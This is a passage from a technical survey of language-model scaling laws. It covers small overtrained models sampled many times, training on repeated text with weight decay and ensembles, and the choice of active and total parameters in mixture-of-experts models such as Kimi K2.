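| Simple reasoning | 37 million, 27 attempts | 57.9% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million, 12 attempts | 14.6% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 5.8% |
| Commonsense causes | 37 million, 27 attempts | 8.1% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 1.4% |
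| Spatial reasoning | 37 million, 27 attempts | 6.0% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 1.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 37 million, 27 attempts | 1.4% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 0.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 37 million, 27 attempts | 1.2% | 611 million, 2 attempts | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149 million, 7 attempts | 0.14% | 611 million, 2 attempts | 0.07% |

The small model scored higher every time, but several of its scores are so low that neither model would be useful. Low scores also favour the model with more attempts, because pass@k is almost proportional to k when success is rare. On OpenBookQA, the 37-million-parameter model had 24 times as many attempts and scored nearly five times as high, so each of its attempts was roughly a fifth as likely to succeed as one of the larger model's. At higher accuracy, repeated successes on the same easy questions would reduce the advantage of having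 more attempts. LAMBADA and the simple reasoning task are better evidence, since the small model solved about half the questions.

The result held after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. When the team fine-tuned on answers only, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ, against 57.6% for the Chinchilla-optimal one. These were the highest scores in the study, with the smallest relative gap. On ARC-Easy the scores were 8.2% and 3.4%, and on OpenBookQA 2.6% and 0.38%. The recommended number of tokens per parameter fell slightly after fine-tuning, which would be expected if overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but it stayed far above 20.

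Fine-tuning may matter more in practice than it did here. A listener at Roberts's talk pointed out that heavily trained or instruction-tuned models can concentrate on a few answers, which helps the first attempt but makes later ones less useful. Roberts replied that the team had fine-tuned every checkpoint the same way and had not modelled how much fine-tuning to do, according to Snorkel AI. Chen, Raventos and colleagues found in *Rethinking Fine-tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that training with the usual next-token loss can lower pass@N, and that limiting the model's confidence improves mathematical reasoning.

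### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which attempt that is. A proof checker can reliably identify a correct formal proof, but when the task is to guess the last word of a passage, nobody can pick the right word out of 27 guesses without already knowing it.

When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose by more than 15 percentage points, but the best result from majority voting or from a model that scores answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting misses the new correct answers because they appear in too few of the attempts to win.

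Imperfect tests set a different kind of limit. Suppose that a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and that the user submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of attempts grows, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer to a given question approaches

τp / [τp + f(1−p)]

If τ = 1 and a weak model has p = 10% and f = 1.5% on every question, its ceiling is 88%, so a strong model that is right 90% of the time beats it with a single attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in coding tests, where some weak models could not match one attempt from GPT-4o at any inference budget. Iyengar reports that each wrong answer from a stronger model is more likely to pass the tests, with f at 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a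 weak model produces so many more wrong answers that they can still make up a larger share of the answers that pass.

Small models are still sometimes the better choice. In Iyengar's simulations on mathematics problems, always using the strongest model scored about 12 points below the best allocation, mostly because small budgets didn't cover even one attempt from a 70-billion-parameter model. On programming contests with real tests, the gap was less than one point. A developer who uses pass@k to choose a model's size should therefore use the success rate with the checker that users will have instead.

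### Memory and long reasoning

The 2Nk estimate includes only arithmetic. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a term for reading the KV cache and applied the total to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The cache grows much more slowly than the model. For 32,000 tokens, the smallest model needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache and the largest 8 gigabytes. By the 2N rule, one attempt from the largest model requires as much arithmetic as 53 from the smallest, but it requires only as much cache reading as about 2.3 attempts of the same length.

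When only arithmetic was counted, many attempts from a small model reached high accuracy on competition mathematics with the least compute. When memory was counted too, it was better to move up to a 14-billion-parameter model before adding attempts. For another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. The models were already trained, so the comparison doesn't show what longer training would have done for the small ones. It also assumed that correct answers could always be recognized.

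If the cost of an attempt grows as N^s instead of N, the extra term in the Train-to-Test condition for the best size becomes sγG/k^γ. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters multiplies the cache size by only 1.18, so s is about 0.24 where cache reading dominates the cost. The extra term, which favours a smaller model, is then only about a quarter as large at the same k. The short answers in the experiment hardly use the cache, but reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per attempt.

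A model can also spend its budget on one long answer instead of many short ones. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five models of up to 70 billion parameters on more than 4,000 problems each. Larger models solved larger and harder problems, but there was little evidence that they needed fewer tokens, which would have offset their higher compute per token. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that only their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens.

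### From 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP

Roberts's team extended its forecast to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400,000 times its largest run. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), fits to separate samples of 128 small runs each diverged from one another when extrapolated far beyond the data, as the Chinchilla refits did, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor varied so much. The agreement between the team's two models gives some support to the direction of the forecast, but both models use the same checkpoints and assume perfect recognition of correct answers.

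No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared since April. Roberts's talk offers one outside comparison, LFM2.5-350M, which Liquid AI released on the day the team finished its paper. The model has 350 million parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter, which is close to the forecast. This shows that a developer was willing to train at that ratio, but Liquid AI may have wanted a small model because it is cheap to run, and the comparison includes no larger model trained with the same 5.9 × 10²² FLOP.

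## Training on repeated data: model size when unique text runs short

Overtraining a small model takes a lot of text, and every law so far assumes that a developer can always find more. But pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows by about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again, and each pass through it is called an epoch.

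Training a model of size N for R epochs on U unique tokens takes 6NUR FLOP. If compute and unique text are both fixed, doubling the model's size halves the number of epochs. The laws in this section differ on how to divide compute between model size and epochs, and on whether very large models are worth training on a small stock of text.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They found that repeating the data a few times does almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

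Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))]

The constant r sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the fit gave about 15. With that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. Training on the same text can never be worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text, however many times it is repeated.

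Parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for the unique text also lose value, with a constant of 5.31, compared with 15 for repeated epochs. The smaller constant means that extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs, so under the law, most additional compute goes into epochs. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law recommended 8.7 billion parameters, or about seven epochs. A model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for about ten epochs, reached a lower loss.

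The formula cannot predict that loss will rise with too many epochs or parameters, a limitation its creators acknowledged. Loss eventually rose in their experiments, but in the formula, effective data and effective parameters can only level off. They expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training text, could prevent the rise, and left it out of the formula. As a result, the formula badly underestimated the loss of models that trained for 44 epochs.

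### A penalty for overfitting

That rise is overfitting. The model learns accidental details of its training text, which lowers the loss on that text and raises it on anything new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues at Cornell University give it a term of its own in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R−1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but each repetition increases the fourth term. This penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller amounts of unique text, and it is zero when the model sees each token only once. A simpler version of the penalty, P × (R−1) × N/U, has a single constant and fits nearly as well.

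The experiments used web text, 15 million to 1 billion parameters and 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The runs with repetition covered a narrower range, up to 500 million parameters, 800 million unique tokens and 16 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law recommended for budgets outside the fit. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

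| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The 0.7-billion-parameter model had reached 2.92 on the same text after a run of only five epochs, so twice the compute made it worse.

This advice is the reverse of what Muennighoff and colleagues recommended. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinchilla constants in the older law, which Muennighoff's team took from other people's runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variance in the team's own single-epoch results, compared with 99% after refitting. With refitted constants, the number that governs how quickly extra parameters lose value rises from 5.31 to 3,294. Large models then lose almost none of their value, and the older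 law also implies using larger models.

The direct test at 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP fits either recommendation, even though the smaller model won. With the constants that Lovelace's team fitted to Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, the best size for fresh text at that budget is about 5.5 billion parameters. Both models were larger than that, with about 6.3 billion parameters for the winner and 8.7 billion for the loser.

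### Five times the size, five epochs

A forecast of model sizes, discussed later, uses the Cornell work's result that when unique text is 25 times too scarce, the best model is five times the usual compute-optimal size and trains for five epochs. The two factors must multiply to 25 because compute is fixed, so the experiments determine only how the 25 is split between model size and epochs.

The closest match among the published tests had 500 million unique tokens, 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and strong weight decay, a form of regularisation explained below. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget calls for 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, so the text was 20 times too scarce. The law recommended 2.5 billion parameters and four epochs. Its published constants for strong weight decay give these predictions, with a floor of 2.05:

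| Epochs | Parameters | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Penalty for overfitting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 5 billion | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 2.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 2.82 |
| 8 | 1.25 billion | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 2.83 |
| 16 | 0.63 billion | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2.89 |

The team trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model and measured a loss of 2.81, close to the prediction. However, it did not train the neighbouring sizes with the same weight decay, and the predicted minimum is shallow. A model half as large has a predicted loss only 0.015 higher and costs half as much to use. In another test, with only 1/23 of the unique text needed, the law predicted that the best model would be about four times the usual size, trained for six epochs.

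The figure of "five times" also depends on taking 20 tokens per parameter as the standard. According to the team's own single-epoch fit for strong weight decay, the best model for fresh text at this budget has about 1.5 billion parameters and is trained on 3.4 billion tokens. By that standard, training needed only seven times as much text as was available, and the recommended model was less than twice the usual size. The fit may be biased towards large models because every run used a learning rate of 0.0002, regardless of model size. Kim and colleagues found that the best learning rates for models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters were five to fifteen times higher, with smaller models doing best at the higher rates.

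The recommended number of epochs at first rises with compute, but at much larger budgets it oddly falls, and all the growth goes into model size. Because the penalty is zero for a single epoch, the law recommends one pass through the text with an ever larger model as compute grows without limit. This part of the curve is entirely extrapolated, since the largest model in the single-epoch experiments had about 1.1 billion parameters.

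### A largest useful model

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, come to the opposite conclusion about unlimited compute. In their law, a model can be too large for its text however long or briefly it trains:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1+h)

h = a/N^α + b/(UR)^β + cN^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The fraction h/(1+h) keeps the loss between L₀ and the floor E, and when h is small the law behaves much like Chinchilla's. The three parts of h penalize a small model, short training and overfitting. The exponents have the same letters as in the Cornell law but different values and roles.

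The loss always rises with h, so the best size is the one that minimises h. With compute fixed, the number of tokens processed, UR, is C/6N. Setting the slope to zero gives

αa/N^α = βb/(UR)^β + γcN^γ/U^δ

As compute grows, the first term on the right fades away. The other two terms then balance at

N_max = (αa/γc)^(1/(α+γ)) × U^(δ/(α+γ))

The best size rises only as far as this limit, much as a fixed inference budget limits the size in Train-to-Test scaling. Only more unique text can raise the limit. Once a model is near it, further compute can only go into more epochs. These never raise the loss in this law, because Bryant and Liu record the lowest validation loss at any point in a run. The Cornell team recorded the loss at the end of each run, which includes any increase caused by the last epochs.

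In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the limit appeared at around 250,000 parameters. There is less evidence for language models. Bryant and Liu refitted their law to five published sets of language-model runs, and it predicted held-out results better than the five rival formulas in every set, but only Muennighoff's set includes repeated text. In Bryant and Liu's own language experiment, which used a collection of simple stories, Muennighoff's formula predicted the runs with the most compute better than their law did. They also state that a fit holds only for one training recipe, including its regularisation.

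### Raising the limit with weight decay

Kim and colleagues had already shown how much the training recipe matters. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after the team had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each.

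They then tuned weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. This makes it harder for the model to store details that help with only a few passages. The usual setting is 0.1. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual strength, with 8 to 16 epochs.

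With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in size, up to a model with 140 times as many parameters as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter allows for 200 million tokens. Because both sets of runs used the same text and model sizes, this is the best evidence that a limit on useful size depends on the training recipe as well as the text.

The gains from size still run out. Kim's team fitted

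L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. By this formula, going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss from 3.60 to 3.47, and every further increase, however large, is worth less than 0.04. The formula has three constants and rests on four model sizes, so the value of 3.43 is only a rough estimate, though it moved by at most 0.02 when the team repeated the runs with different random seeds.

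The Cornell results also support stronger weight decay, but only when repetition is heavy. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the single overfitting constant P by about 70%, but also raised the loss of models that saw their text only once. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that the stronger setting would begin to give a lower loss at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommended model with strong weight decay reached a loss of 3.01, compared with 3.14 for the ordinary setting.

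Strong weight decay does not always favour a larger model, though. In that last comparison, the recommended size was 1 billion parameters with strong weight decay and 3 billion without it. When repetition does less damage, a developer with a fixed budget can afford more epochs, six here instead of two, and that leaves less compute for size. If compute is unlimited and the number of epochs is fixed, the effect goes the other way. The simple penalty then puts the best size at

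N = [αAU / (P(R−1))]^(1/(1+α))

and the measured fall in P makes it about 2.5 times as large.

### Many models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than 3.43, the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The team estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models were added. That limit fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay, which made the individual models worse but improved the ensemble. Ensembles may help because a single model tends to rely on a few of the useful patterns in the text, while models with different starting points pick up different ones, an explanation Kim's team takes from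 earlier theoretical work.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar advantage on 100 million tokens. Ensembles of four models had a loss about 0.15 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters. A developer short of text may therefore do better to train four small models than one large one.

Training each member of an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute. *q0* (2026) describes a method that needs less because it takes several models from one training run. The learning rate starts high and falls almost to zero, at which point the developer saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot. The learning rate then jumps back up, which pushes the parameters away from that solution and towards another, and the cycle repeats. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used 64 such cycles on descriptions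 of molecules. The individual snapshots levelled off at a loss of about 0.600, and averaging them reduced the loss to 0.5935. A conventional run with a well-chosen number of epochs reached 0.6095.

Every model in an ensemble processes every token, so running eight 300-million-parameter models takes as much compute as running one model with 2.4 billion parameters. Kim's team avoided most of this extra compute by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one or an ensemble. A single 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and still reached a loss below 3.43. When text is scarce, the best size to train can therefore be much larger than the size a developer deploys.

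### Seven thousand times Chinchilla

In October 2026 a team at the company Q Labs combined these ideas in one law, which Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarise. It has the Cornell law's four terms and subtracts a fifth for an ensemble of M members:

F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

This gain is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as members are added. The team also searched for the best weight decay at many combinations of text quantity, model size and epochs, and found that it grows steeply with both model size and epochs.

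When the amount of unique text is fixed, the law's optimal model size, number of epochs and number of ensemble members all keep growing with compute. For 5 trillion unique tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives at most 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the new law gives about 1.75 quadrillion, roughly 7,000 times as many.

That number is the total parameter count of all the ensemble's members. If every member were trained separately, the 6ND rule implies that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough to train 1.75 quadrillion parameters for fewer than two epochs on the text. The prescribed models each train for several epochs, so some members must be snapshots from the same training run, which share its compute. Without distillation, running the whole ensemble would also take 7,000 times as much compute per token as running the Chinchilla model.

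The law was fitted to much smaller runs. The weight-decay fits that Vegesna and colleagues show used 50 million unique tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. The rule for weight decay and learning rate came within 0.01 of the best loss when the team tested it at 16 times the compute of the fitted runs, which is a useful check but a far smaller extrapolation than the one to 10²⁹ FLOP. Kim's largest single model took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and 10²⁹ is more than 7 billion times that. Over such a range, small errors in the exponents would change the answer enormously, as they did when the Chinchilla refits diverged over a factor of only 100,000.

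The evidence supports the general direction better than it supports the number. Kim's experiments show that stronger regularisation makes larger models useful, and three separate groups found that ensembles helped. These results don't show that the gains continue for ten more orders of magnitude.

### One law for each recipe

Researchers disagree over whether the best model size levels off, largely because they hold different things constant. Bryant and Liu hold the training recipe fixed within each fit, so its tendency to overfit becomes a constant, c, and any positive c implies a largest useful model size, N_max. The Q Labs team adjusts the recipe as the model grows. If stronger weight decay keeps reducing c, N_max keeps rising, and each law can be correct for its own experiments.

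Lovelace and colleagues fitted the simple penalty to several sets of runs. Four of them show how far its constant depends on the set-up:

| Runs | Overfitting constant P |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (web text), weight decay 0.1 | 0.0231 |
| FineWeb-Edu (more strictly filtered text), weight decay 0.1 | 0.0218 |
| FineWeb, weight decay 1.0 | 0.0071 |
| Muennighoff's runs on C4, another collection of web text | 0.0029 |

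Stricter filtering barely changed the constant, while weight decay changed it by a factor of three. The constant differed by a factor of eight between these runs and Muennighoff's. Muennighoff's models had a different architecture, tokenizer and training text, so it is impossible to tell which difference made repetition so much less harmful there.

The number of epochs in the experiments also matters. In the Cornell runs, which stopped at 16 epochs, the damage grew as the number of repetitions to the power 1.68, so each extra epoch did more damage than the one before. In Muennighoff's runs, which went up to 64 epochs in this analysis, the exponent was 1.04, so each epoch did about the same damage. A developer who extends the Cornell curve to 64 epochs will therefore expect far more overfitting than one who uses the Muennighoff curve. The exponent for the Cornell runs is not settled either,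 since *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), which uses the same penalty to study machine-rewritten text, gives it as 1.84.

The choice of formula can also change the forecast when the measurements hardly differ. Kim and colleagues report an exponent of 1.02 for the gain from size, and *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* reports 0.024. Most of the gap comes from the floor, which is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Kim's team uses a different floor for each amount of text, 3.43 for 200 million tokens, while the other analysis uses a single floor of 1.25. Measured from 1.25, Kim's curve has an exponent of only about 0.04 between 300 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Within the tested range, both formulas describe a loss that falls slowly with size. For larger models, Kim's formula predicts almost no further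 gain, while under the other formula the loss can keep falling to far below 3.43.

New training techniques keep changing what these laws have to describe. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* adds a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of its input hidden at random. This lowered the loss of models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong weight decay. Satheesh and colleagues pass each token through the same layers two or three times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. Their 113-million-parameter model of crystal structures does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 300 million. For such a model, the parameter count no longer determines how much computation training takes, so a developer has to choose the two separately.

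## Kimi K2: choosing active and total parameters separately

Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 475 per active parameter. By the 6ND rule, training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twelfth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B. For the same compute as K2, the refitted Chinchilla constants give an optimal dense model size of about 170 billion parameters. K2 uses a fifth as many parameters per token but has six times as many in total, so a law with a single parameter count, N, cannot determine whether K2 is too large or too small.

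### Why 384 experts

Moonshot started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open model from the company DeepSeek, and changed a few numbers:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1,040 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |

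The larger number of experts came from a set of small-scale experiments that Moonshot describes in its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Every model sent each token through eight chosen experts and one shared expert that processes all tokens. Only the number of experts to choose from varied, so the computation per token stayed the same. Training loss and validation loss both fell each time Moonshot added experts. With 48 times as many experts as each token uses, a model reached a validation loss of 1.5 with the least compute, and the others needed more:

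| Experts available per expert used | Compute to reach a loss of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 1 |

Raising sparsity, the ratio of total to active experts, from 8 to 16 saves 18% of the compute, and going from 16 to 32 saves 17%. Going from 32 to 48 saves another 13% with only 50% more experts, so the savings had not begun to shrink relative to the increase in experts. Moonshot stopped at 48 because more experts make the infrastructure more complex, although its experiments did not find a sparsity that minimised compute.

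Going from 256 to 384 experts adds about 340 billion parameters, because each expert has about 44 million parameters per layer and 60 of K2's layers contain experts. Moonshot accepted nearly 50% more memory in exchange for a saving in training compute, which would be 13% if the small-scale result holds at K2's size. During training, the parameters and their gradient buffers took about 6 terabytes of memory, which Moonshot spread over groups of 256 chips.

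K2's sparsity ratio is 48 counting experts but 32 counting parameters. The difference comes from the parts that every token uses, mainly attention and the shared expert, which make up roughly 11 billion of the 32.6 billion active parameters. Comparisons between models can be misleading if one ratio counts experts and the other counts parameters.

### Half the attention heads

Each attention layer has several heads, which retrieve information from the earlier text in parallel and in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 has about twice as many heads per layer as it has layers. Moonshot tested this ratio at several compute budgets and found that doubling the number of heads lowered validation loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Both models in each comparison were trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with more heads used more compute. At equal compute, its advantage would have been even smaller.

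The extra compute needed for more attention heads depends on the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, a version of K2 with 128 heads would need 83% more FLOP to run than the version with 64. Moonshot chose 64 because it designed K2 for agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with software tools and has to keep a long record of them in its context. The 2N rule leaves out the compute that depends on text length, so it misses almost all of this saving. Halving the heads does account for most of the drop in active parameters from DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion to K2's 32.6 billion, since the two models have the same number of layers and use the same number of experts per token.

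### Larger in total, smaller in use

Moonshot's experiments held the active parameters fixed. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead held training compute fixed and varied both active and total parameters. They trained mixture-of-experts models at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with up to 98% of the experts inactive for each token. At each budget, they fitted a smooth surface to the loss as a function of model size and sparsity, which extends the IsoFLOP curve to two dimensions.

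For any fixed sparsity, a slice through the surface looks like an ordinary IsoFLOP curve, with the lowest loss at the best model size. As sparsity rises, the best model has more total parameters but fewer active ones, and its loss falls. This pattern held at every compute budget.

The best number of tokens per active parameter then has to rise quickly. Since D = C/(6N_act),

D/N_act = C/(6N_act²)

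so if greater sparsity halves the best active size, the same compute pays for twice as many tokens and the ratio quadruples. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models, and a developer who applies it to the active parameters of a sparse model will build one that is too large and train it on too little text.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, by a team at Amazon, confirms these trends with about 150 training runs of its own and publishes constants that allow a calculation. Its law starts from the formula of Abnar and colleagues. With r for the sparsity ratio by parameters, the law is

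L = E + A/N_tot^α + B/D^β + c × r^λ + j × r^δ / (N_tot^γ × G^η)

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula with total parameters as the model's size. The other two are penalties for using only a small share of those parameters on each token. G sets how narrow the experts are. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the layer it replaces in a dense model. Narrower experts reduce the last penalty because the model can use a more precise combination of them for each token.

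The published constants are E = 0.3129, A = 8.462, α = 0.1048, B = 88.32, β = 0.2070, c = 0.1828, λ = 0.1249, j = 0.7123, δ = 0.5567, γ = 0.1702 and η = 0.9513. Minimising the loss at 10²² FLOP with G = 4 gives:

| Sparsity ratio | Best active size | Best total size | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 billion | 12 billion | 270 billion | 44 | 1.639 |
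| 8 | 4.0 billion | 32 billion | 420 billion | 104 | 1.578 |
| 32 | 2.7 billion | 87 billion | 610 billion | 226 | 1.537 |
| 50 | 2.4 billion | 121 billion | 690 billion | 283 | 1.529 |

The best model in the third row has seven times as many total parameters as the best model in the first row but fewer than half as many active parameters, and it needs five times as many tokens per active parameter.

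The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. The budget is twelve times the largest one in the fit, and three of the four rows exceed the fitted runs' maximum of 70 tokens per active parameter. The ratio also changes with the budget. Under this law, the best active size grows roughly as C^0.66, so tokens per active parameter fall by about half with every tenfold increase in compute. At K2's budget and sparsity, the law gives an optimum of about 120 billion active parameters and fewer than 40 tokens for each, compared with K2's 475, but that is an extrapolation of several thousandfold.

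The terms mean little separately. λ is negative in the fit by Abnar and colleagues but positive in the Amazon fit. The Amazon team found that its data determined only β and η, while the other constants could shift together without changing the predictions much.

### A limit on memory

These calculations don't account for the memory needed to store parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) fitted a joint scaling law for active parameters, training tokens and the number of experts. According to the summary of their result in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, adding experts keeps lowering the loss at the same computation per token, so the practical choice is to add experts until the model fills the available memory.

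They also argue that a mixture-of-experts model can use memory more efficiently than a dense one, even though most of its parameters are unused for any given token. Suppose memory holds 8 billion parameters. A dense model of that size uses 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each training token. A sparse model with the same total and 2 billion active parameters uses a quarter of that, so it can train on four times as much text with the same compute, and it needs less compute to run afterwards. The sparse model performs better if the additional text helps it more than the reduced computation per token hurts it.

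With the total size fixed, there is therefore a best sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that loss rises on either side of it. Making a small model very sparse hurts performance because the model needs most of its parameters for every token. A model that is large for its compute budget benefits from sparsity because it would otherwise train on too little text. Above some total size, the best sparsity approaches 100%.

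Their paper contradicts itself on how this optimum changes as the training budget grows. The first version states that the best sparsity rises. A later version states in the main text that it falls and in the summary that it rises. The formula implies that it falls, whatever the constants are. With total parameters fixed, the budget affects only the penalty for limited data. A larger budget shrinks that penalty, so the extra tokens that sparsity allows become less valuable. A developer with a fixed amount of memory and a growing compute budget should therefore activate a larger share of the model.

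### Charging for the hardware

If memory is unlimited and only FLOPs matter, the Amazon team found no best sparsity within the range of its data. The predicted loss kept falling all the way to the sparsest models, where more than 98% of the parameters are inactive. Under the team's formula, the loss would eventually rise, because the penalties grow without limit as the active share approaches zero.

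Real chips slow down long before that. One reason is that although each token uses only a few experts, a batch of tokens soon uses all of them. The chips then have to read all the parameters from memory while doing arithmetic with only the active ones. *Kairos* (2026) estimates that the batch needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy grows in proportion to the sparsity ratio, with 200 to 300 tokens needed for a dense model and about 2,400 on an Nvidia H100 at a ratio of 8. By the same formula, K2's ratio of 32 requires nearly 10,000.

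Sparse models also spend time moving data. Their experts are spread over many chips, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the work breaks up into many small matrix multiplications, which chips handle inefficiently. If each expert receives too few tokens per step, using fewer FLOP no longer saves time.

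The Amazon team builds these costs into the choice of model by replacing the compute budget with a number of chips and a number of days. The useful compute is

chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. It differs from one design to another, so two models trained on the same chips for the same time don't get the same number of FLOP. The team's method goes through possible designs, finds the fastest way to spread each one over the chips, works out how many tokens it could train on in the time available, and picks the design with the lowest predicted loss.

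A program estimates utilisation by adding up the time for one training step from measurements on real chips. The team timed matrix multiplications of many shapes, including the small ones that experts produce, and the exchange of data within and between machines. The program also counts idle time. Large models are often split into stages on different chips, and some chips have to wait at the start and end of each step. With P stages and n batches, this waiting adds about (P − 1)/n of the computing time, or 22% for eight stages and 32 batches. The program excludes designs that don't fit in memory. In tests on models with up to 18 billion active and 434 billion total parameters, the predicted utilisation was off by 9% to 13% on average.

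When these costs are included, there is an optimal level of sparsity. In one example, the FLOP-only method recommends a model with 98.5% of its parameters inactive and a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cluster of 32 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, would need a utilisation of at least 10.6% to deliver that in five days, and designs with more than 96% of their parameters inactive are too slow to reach it. The best design for those five days has a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design.

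For a larger cluster of 256 B200s running for 20 days, the method gives a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and about 330 billion in total, trained on 1.42 trillion tokens. Each layer has 96 experts, and each token uses two of them. Training this model takes 1.23 × 10²³ FLOP. A less sparse model with coarser experts would run faster, performing 1.94 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time, but its predicted final loss is higher, so it is also a mistake to choose whichever model keeps the chips busiest.

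The best share of inactive parameters stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, a sparsity ratio of 12 to 27, and showed no steady trend with the budget. The budgets tested ranged from 10 to 40 days and from 128 to 1,024 chips. Bigger clusters mainly raised the best active size, which reached 58 billion parameters with the largest cluster.

The team then trained four of its ranked designs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. Two of them show how the choice of yardstick can change the winner:

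| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 250 billion | 126 billion |
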